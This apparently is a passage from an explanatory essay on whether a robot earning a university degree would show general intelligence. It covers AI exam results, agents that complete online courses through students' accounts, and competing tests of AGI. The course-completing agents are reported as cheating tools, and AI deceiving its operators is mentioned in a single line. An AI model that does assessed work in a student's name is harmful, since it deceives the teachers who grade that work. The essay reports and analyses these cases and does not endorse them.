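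All these results come from models that are now old. In August 2026 an MIT committee of staff and students reported that AI could produce credible answers to "almost any written assignment" in the university's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, proofs, coding, and problems in mathematics and science (MIT, 2026). This is a judgement by people who set, mark and do such assignments, not the result of a graded trial. The committee also says students can now use AI coding tools to build nearly production-quality software in a single term, so GPT-4's poor marks for project code in 2024 are a bad guide to current models' abilities.

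Until recently, a person usually had to copy the questions into a chatbot and hand in the answers, but AI agents can now do this too. One agent, Einstein, logs into Canvas, a website many universities use to run courses, and completes entire online courses, according to Scapin (2026), in *Agentic AI Can Complete Whole Courses for Students. Now What?* According to the sales page for an agent of this kind, quoted on the blog NeuroDojo (2026), the agent has a virtual computer with a browser, where it can watch videos, read documents and fill in forms, and it submits work through the student's own account.

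By August, some American students were having AI agents do whole courses, including the quizzes, lecture videos, essays and discussion forums, according to Internet Info Agency's *U.S. Students Use AI Agents to Attend Classes, Sparking Education Concerns* (2026). IT之家's *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026) attributes the story to The New York Times. In November, The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) covered a dispute over another app that completes and submits college homework. *Disrupting STEM Education with MATLAB and Agentic AI* (2026), an abstract from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, says agents can operate course websites without human help after the first prompt.

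In such a course, the student may provide little more than a name and a password. The reports are better evidence that agents can complete the work than that they get good marks, since sales pages and stories about cheating aren't graded trials. Still, students would have little reason to keep using an agent that failed their courses.

In the Tokyo and Illinois trials, the model didn't take exams in a supervised room as a student would. People gave it the questions, so it didn't have to sit in an exam hall and read a paper through its own camera. Oral exams are harder to judge. Flynn answered an admissions panel's questions aloud, but this was an interview about its interests and opinions, not an exam in a subject. The MIT committee recommends oral exams, semester-long portfolios, and conversations in class about work done outside it, because these are less vulnerable to AI. If universities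 follow that advice, less of a degree will depend on the work that machines already do well.

### Laboratory and group work

Laboratory courses have been an obstacle since the first studies of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT & Mechanical Engineering* (2023) reports that Deshpande and Szefer found ChatGPT could not pass an introductory computer engineering course. It did well on general concepts, but it couldn't handle images and had difficulty with the hands-on labs. Later models can read images, as the screenshots in the Illinois study show, but a language model still needs a robot or a person to handle the equipment.

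Robots carry out real experiments. Xinhua photographs from November 2025 show researchers adjusting two of them, Xiaolin and Xiaolai, in a chemistry laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China. These robots do research rather than take courses, and the robot benchmark results in the previous section make it doubtful that a robot could reliably complete a whole teaching laboratory course. The MIT committee thinks that learning goals built around laboratory work, projects or performance may need little adjustment in response to AI.

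The evidence on group work comes mostly from Bina48's presentation and debate and from Flynn's classes in Vienna. Melissa Logan, one of Flynn's lecturers, praised its enthusiasm in discussions and joked that other students should follow its example. One classmate treated it as a therapist, and another tried to make it fall in love. These accounts show that people will talk to a machine in class, but not how much of a joint assignment it can do or whether its partners would have done better without it.

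### Several years of study

The studies that span many courses cover years of material, but the models didn't spend years learning it. In the Illinois trial, for example, the researchers chose the notes for each question, so ChatGPT never had to identify the relevant earlier lecture. Xueba 01 is supposed to study continuously, but even if it keeps to its four-year schedule, it won't finish until 2029.

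AI agents can now work on their own for much longer than GPT-4 could. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the result itself. The tasks may well be harder than undergraduate work, but a person directs the system, and a few days is a small fraction of the time a degree takes.

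Universities divide degrees into courses and courses into short assignments, so an agent that can finish each piece might get a long way without remembering much from one year to the next. It would have more trouble with a final-year project or an advanced course that builds on earlier ones. Nobody has yet shown a machine choosing its courses, recovering from a bad first year and carrying on to graduation.

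### Which parts are done?

As far as public reports show, no machine has met Goertzel's full condition or come close to meeting all of it. The systems with the best marks are software. Bina48 and Xueba 01 are robots, but neither has a documented record of passing a degree's worth of assessed courses.

| Part of a degree | Finding to December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Admission | Done on written entrance exams. Universities have also admitted machines, but with people behind the application. |
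| Attendance | Done only with human help, such as a video link or someone to set up a laptop. |
| Coursework | Done for most written work. Agents can also work through online courses using a student's account. |
| Examinations | Done for many written exams when people supply the questions. There is no good evidence for oral exams. |
| Laboratory work | No good evidence that a robot can complete a teaching laboratory course. |
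| Group work | Machines have taken part with human help, but there is no good evidence of how much they contributed. |
| Several years of continuous study | No good evidence. |

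## What would a pass or a failure show?

If a robot earned a degree, Goertzel would say that AGI existed. Sceptics would ask how the robot had earned it, because machines have already used narrower means to do two things that experts could take for signs of general intelligence.

### Does a pass prove general intelligence?

Chess is the older example. In a 1958 passage that MIRI quotes, Allen Newell and two colleagues wrote that the builder of a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good still expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Then Deep Blue won, and it could do nothing else. Newell and his colleagues had foreseen this possibility. They wrote that there might be a trick to chess, something like the wheel as a substitute for the leg, that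 would let a machine play very well without revealing anything about human thought, but they saw no sign of one.

Driving is the other example. Muehlhauser said that if he had been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might well have taken a car like Google's as a sign of AGI, because it acts quickly and on its own in an unpredictable world. Google made the car work using what he called "cheats", such as first making precise maps of almost every road and parking lot in the country.

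The most likely trick for earning a degree is what Adams and colleagues called the "big switch statement". In programming, a switch statement checks which of several cases applies and runs the code for that case. Similarly, a team could write a narrow program for each task on a list and a simple selector to choose between them. A degree is also a list of tasks, so the robot might have one program for essays, one for equations and one for handling glassware.

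Muehlhauser imagined something similar, a "Kludge AI" made by combining the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. He noted that this roughly describes most people too. The Kludge AI could not apply what it had learned in one field to another, or deal with a fairly arbitrary new problem.

Adams and colleagues didn't rule out that human intelligence is itself a big switch statement, choosing a narrow program for each task, though they didn't want to encourage the approach. Their main reply was that many of the abilities on their list involve learning and generalising. The programs needed to cover those abilities could each learn a great deal, so they would no longer be very narrow. This reply applies to the college test only if the robot has to learn from the course. If its builders know the syllabus in advance, they can write a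 program for each module.

The robot's developers may deserve some of the credit for the result. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, argued that tests of specialised systems often evaluate the researchers, and that it was Deep Blue's team that beat Garry Kasparov, with the help of a powerful computer. He distinguished between evaluating how well a system does a set task and evaluating what it can learn to do. A degree is a set of tasks, but employers treat it as evidence of what a graduate can learn to do.

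### Does a degree measure the same thing in a machine?

Employers can treat a degree as evidence of wider ability because a person who passes chemistry exams can usually do much that the exams didn't test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that nobody should assume the same of a machine. Test designers calibrate an exam on a particular human population, and its scores may not mean the same thing outside that population.

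A test can transfer from one group to another if it has measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they come from. Formally, let X be the test score, ξ the ability the test is supposed to measure and g the test-taker's group. The test is invariant if F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y) for every ability level y and every group g, where F is the distribution of scores.

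Prior reading could easily make the same exam mark indicate less understanding in a machine than in a student. Suppose the two understand acids equally well, but the machine has read the textbook's worked solutions and twenty years of past papers. The machine will probably score higher. The exam would still show that the machine can answer such questions, which may be all that a user needs, but it would be a poorer guide to what else the machine can do.

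Goertzel made a related point in 2011, in the discussion below *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011). He said that people who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs that solved analogy problems reasonably well at the time had none. He was objecting to IQ-style tests, but the objection applies to university exams too.

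In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why a short exam works for people. People misunderstand a concept in relatively few ways, and they do so consistently. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Examiners can therefore find a small set of questions that only a person who understands the concept will answer all correctly. The researchers call this set a keystone. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person would, and so get the whole keystone right but other questions wrong. The researchers call this "potemkin" understanding, after Potemkin's fake villages.

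"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after giving a correct definition, they failed 40% of the tasks when asked to produce an example, and the same share when asked to edit one. They also misclassified more than a quarter of the examples they were given, where guessing would have got half wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. These models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

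A degree is good at exposing misunderstandings because it tests the same concept many times in different ways. A chemistry student defines a buffer solution in an exam, calculates with one in a problem set, makes one in the laboratory and perhaps has to explain in an oral why it failed. A misunderstanding that gets through the exam may not get through the rest. Compulsory parts also help. Hernández-Orallo contrasts average performance, in which strong results make up for weak ones, with worst-case performance, which is only as good as the weakest result. ChatGPT's B in the Illinois course was an average. A degree with compulsory laboratory work and a compulsory project is partly a worst-case test, which should be much harder for a collection of narrow programs to pass.

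Richard Loosemore, commenting on Goertzel and Wigmore's post, proposed judging an AGI by both its skills and how it had learned them. Goertzel thought this sensible but possible to game, since a team could program the finished abilities and have the system reveal them gradually. A robot student that already knew the whole course could likewise reveal a little more of it each term. To rule this out, examiners would need material that didn't exist when the builders finished the robot, such as a new course or a result from that year's research. A strict pass with that precaution would be strong evidence of general intelligence, though not proof.

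### Does a failure prove its absence?

A robot might fail because it couldn't learn organic chemistry, but it might also fail because its fingers slipped on a burette or a university refused to admit it. Having paralysed hands or being turned away by a university doesn't make a person less intelligent, and it seems reasonable to treat machines the same way.

The Levels of AGI framework avoids most of these accidental failures. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, set it out in *Position*. They hold that physical skill makes a system more general but that AGI doesn't require it. They also judge a system by what it could do, even if nobody has put it to use, because real-world use brings in legal and social obstacles that have little to do with ability. Goertzel's wording conflicts with both principles, since his student has to be a robot and has to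 enrol.

The framework also replaces the single threshold with five levels above "No AI". An Emerging AGI is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A Competent AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of them. An Expert AGI reaches at least the 90th percentile, an Exceptional AGI reaches at least the 99th, and a Superhuman AGI outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of September 2023 as Emerging. A robot with an ordinary chemistry degree would be hard to place, because the degree is evidence of decent performance in one subject but gives little evidence about most other tasks.

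The framework is hard to apply because Morris and colleagues didn't propose a set of tasks or say what share of them a system would have to pass. Goertzel's sentence is also vague, but universities already have exams and pass marks.

The two approaches are closer on learning. Morris and colleagues treat learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help as essential to generality, and a strict college test covers both. Morris and colleagues also accept that a system may need a body to acquire some kinds of knowledge about the world, which is the best argument for Goertzel's robot. But the body would then be a means of becoming intelligent, and a machine that became intelligent without one shouldn't fail for lacking it.

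We would therefore learn most from a failure if the examiners reported what went wrong. A robot that could not build on its first-year mechanics in the second year, even with good notes and plenty of help from tutors, would have failed at something central. A dropped flask is weaker evidence, although a robot that kept dropping flasks and never adjusted its grip would also show a problem with learning.

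A system can also be very important without coming close to passing. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues judge that it does this better than the world's top scientists. They class it as superhuman but narrow because it performs only this task. Biologists can use it to predict a protein's shape even though it couldn't follow a lecture or write an essay.

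### Could anyone run the test?

Park (2020), in *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, classed the robot college student test as sufficient but intractable. He thought a pass would show that a machine had human-level intelligence, but that hardly anyone could use the test in research. It was far too difficult for the systems of the time, because the machine had to have language already and nobody knew how to build one that could learn a language. The test also needed human participants. Park pointed out that a program had needed 200 years of play to master the video game StarCraft II, which people master in a few years, and nobody could afford to pay teachers for that long. Researchers also couldn't repeat the test exactly, since people never respond in quite the same way twice.

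Large language models have made the first complaint out of date. They have also weakened the second, because they learn mostly from text, before they would meet a teacher. A team could respond to the third by enrolling copies of the same robot at ten universities, which is more repetition than anyone can arrange with a human student.

The length of a degree is a bigger problem now than it was in 2020. A model that enrolled this autumn would graduate in 2030, and its developer would probably have replaced it several times by then. Jones and Bergen couldn't repeat their Turing test with GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn it. If the team upgraded the robot's model every summer, it would be hard to say what had earned the degree.

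Park wanted a test that was easier to run but still sufficient. He started from three kinds of learning. An earthworm acts on instinct, which only evolution changes. A rat also learns from its own experience. People can learn from other people's experience as well, mostly through language. If someone tells you that cola is a dark, fizzy drink and that it tasted good, you may choose to drink it as if you had tried it yourself. Park's definition of human-level AI generalises this. For every experience the system could have, there must be a description in symbols that changes its behaviour the same way the experience would.

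Since nobody can check every possible experience, he proposed a language acquisition test. An agent starts with no language and lives in a suitable environment. If it acquires part of a language without explicit rewards for doing so, it has the capacity for human-level intelligence. He argued that an agent able to learn one new description without relying on existing language could keep extending its language until it covered everything.

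Park's group was building SEDRo to make the test cheap and repeatable. SEDRo simulates a baby's life from the womb to twelve months. The simulated baby cries by instinct when it is thirsty, and a simulated mother brings a drink and says "Water!" After enough repetitions, the baby may say "wada" to get a drink. Park admitted it was difficult to program a mother who would respond sensibly to whatever the baby did, and he expected the system to teach a few first words at best.

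The weak point of Park's test is the inference from learning a few words to being able to learn all of language. Park notes that people have taught monkeys sign language, yet he doesn't credit monkeys with human-level intelligence. Language models pose a different difficulty because they start with no language and learn a great deal of it. But they learn it from text, and Park requires words to connect with what the agent senses and does. His test is much more practical than requiring a robot to earn a degree, but a pass would be much weaker evidence of human-level intelligence.

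In January 2026, Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, proposed a compromise called the Turing-AGI test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. A judge designs several days of work that someone could do remotely on a computer with internet access. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls, with feedback from the judge. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Neither the machine nor the human knows the task beforehand, so developers can't tune a model to it, as they can with a published benchmark.

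Ng's test keeps the teaching from Goertzel's test but drops the body, the enrolment and several years. It could also be finished before the model being tested was replaced. But one judge and one job would test only a small sample of human ability, and Ng doesn't say how many different jobs a machine would have to learn. Passing with fifty judges, each of whom had chosen a different kind of work, would be more convincing than passing with one.

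### Why is partial progress harder to measure?

Goertzel and Wigmore named the robot college student test in a 2011 post, a year before the New Scientist article. They thought it was one of the fairly obvious candidates for a test of finished human-level AGI, but conceded that they had no good way to tell whether a system was 25%, 50% or 75% of the way there. For any practical test of progress, such as making coffee or answering questions about a story, some AGI researchers thought only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others thought a narrow program could.

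Their explanation was "cognitive synergy", the idea that general intelligence depends on several processes that work only in combination. Goertzel's later paper *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines it as processes in the same system helping each other when one gets stuck. A student who can't finish a proof by logic might remember a similar problem or draw a diagram, then go back to the logic.

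Goertzel and Wigmore illustrated cognitive synergy with an imaginary AGI made of ten components. It reaches human level with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven. They added a stronger hypothesis, "tricky" cognitive synergy, in which, for any given task, some much simpler system also outperforms the incomplete AGI. This could happen if parts designed to cooperate are harder to build than parts designed to work alone.

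Suppose, for example, that a robot needs four abilities for the titration exercise described earlier: reading the instructions, seeing the colour change, controlling the tap and calculating the answer. With only three of them, it gets no result and scores zero. An automatic titrator, a laboratory machine with a pump and a sensor, gets the right answer every time. A tester who looked only at results would therefore rank the titrator far above a robot with three of the four abilities.

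The obvious remedy is to test each ability separately, for example by showing the robot two flasks and asking which has changed colour. Goertzel and Wigmore would presumably answer that a cheap colour sensor can do that too. But the sensor can't also read the instructions. Russell Wallace made much the same point in the discussion of their post, arguing that a single test reveals little about generality, so progress needs a compound test of many different tasks. Goertzel replied that somebody would still have to decide how much each task counted, and that different weightings would rank different systems first.

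Evidence since 2011 counts against the stronger hypothesis. Language models are unfinished by Goertzel's standard, yet they have improved visibly from year to year on many tests at once, as ChatGPT did on Japan's entrance exams. On Playground's robot benchmarks, two general-purpose models beat every system designed for robots. If tricky synergy applied to these models, narrow programs should have kept beating them until they were nearly complete. The hypothesis could still hold if language models aren't the kind of partly built AGI that Goertzel and Wigmore had in mind, but it would then apply to only one way of building AGI and wouldn't show that partial progress is hard to measure in general.

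The argument is also convenient for anyone with few results to show. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that a lack of impressive intermediate results doesn't necessarily mean a project is on the wrong path. They anticipated that this would look like an attempt to avoid tests, but insisted that it wasn't and that they would celebrate a good measure of progress. The weaker claim that some achievements require several abilities at once is still plausible, and earning a degree is probably one of them.

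Goertzel still proposed ways to measure progress. His roadmap with Adams and colleagues offers a rough scale based on its list of competencies. Doing well on tasks covering a quarter of them, in several scenarios, would be "interesting" progress, half would be "very substantial", and 90% would be "almost there". This scale is compatible with the ten-component example because it measures what a system can do, while the example concerns which parts its builders have finished. In *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) then proposed the APIQ, a measure based on how well a system handles a standard set of queries about the main aspects of human-like intelligence.

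More recent proposals also test abilities separately but try to make the tests harder to game. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* proposes testing an AI system on each cognitive ability with questions withheld from developers, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, and placing the system within the human range for each ability. This can't establish that the abilities work together over several years, as a degree would, but it can show change from one model to the next.

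### How much warning would the test give?

A pass or a failure would show very little. Until the robot graduates, it has officially not passed, but a machine that completes a four-year degree in 2030 may have had most of the necessary abilities in 2026. The delay would be longer if universities took a few years to agree to admit it. People who wanted to prepare for AGI would need to know well before the robot graduated.

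A degree also combines abilities that matter separately for safety. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could become dangerous if it acquired strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. A chemistry degree would certify that knowledge but hardly test ethical reasoning. They expect systems at the Expert level of their framework to displace many workers, and they place most concerns about AI that deceives its operators at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, since people can choose to give a capable system little freedom to act.

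Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the search for a milestone. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything in particular. As the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their view, AI's main effects will depend on its long-term spread through society rather than on sudden breakthroughs. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to control. They make an exception for AI that rapidly and repeatedly improves itself. They doubt this will happen but want early-warning systems for it, and they point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it.

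A robot's graduation would be a poor trigger for policy. Capability tests are still useful, even though capability is different from power, because people need some idea of what a system can do before they decide what to let it control. A test for that purpose should measure specific abilities and be repeatable whenever a new model appears.

Ng would welcome a competition in which every system failed his test, because that would reduce the hype that misleads students about what to study and executives about where to invest. A failure on Goertzel's test could likewise counter claims that AGI has already arrived. But it could also reassure people too much, since a robot that failed chemistry because its hands were clumsy might still know enough to help someone make a poison.
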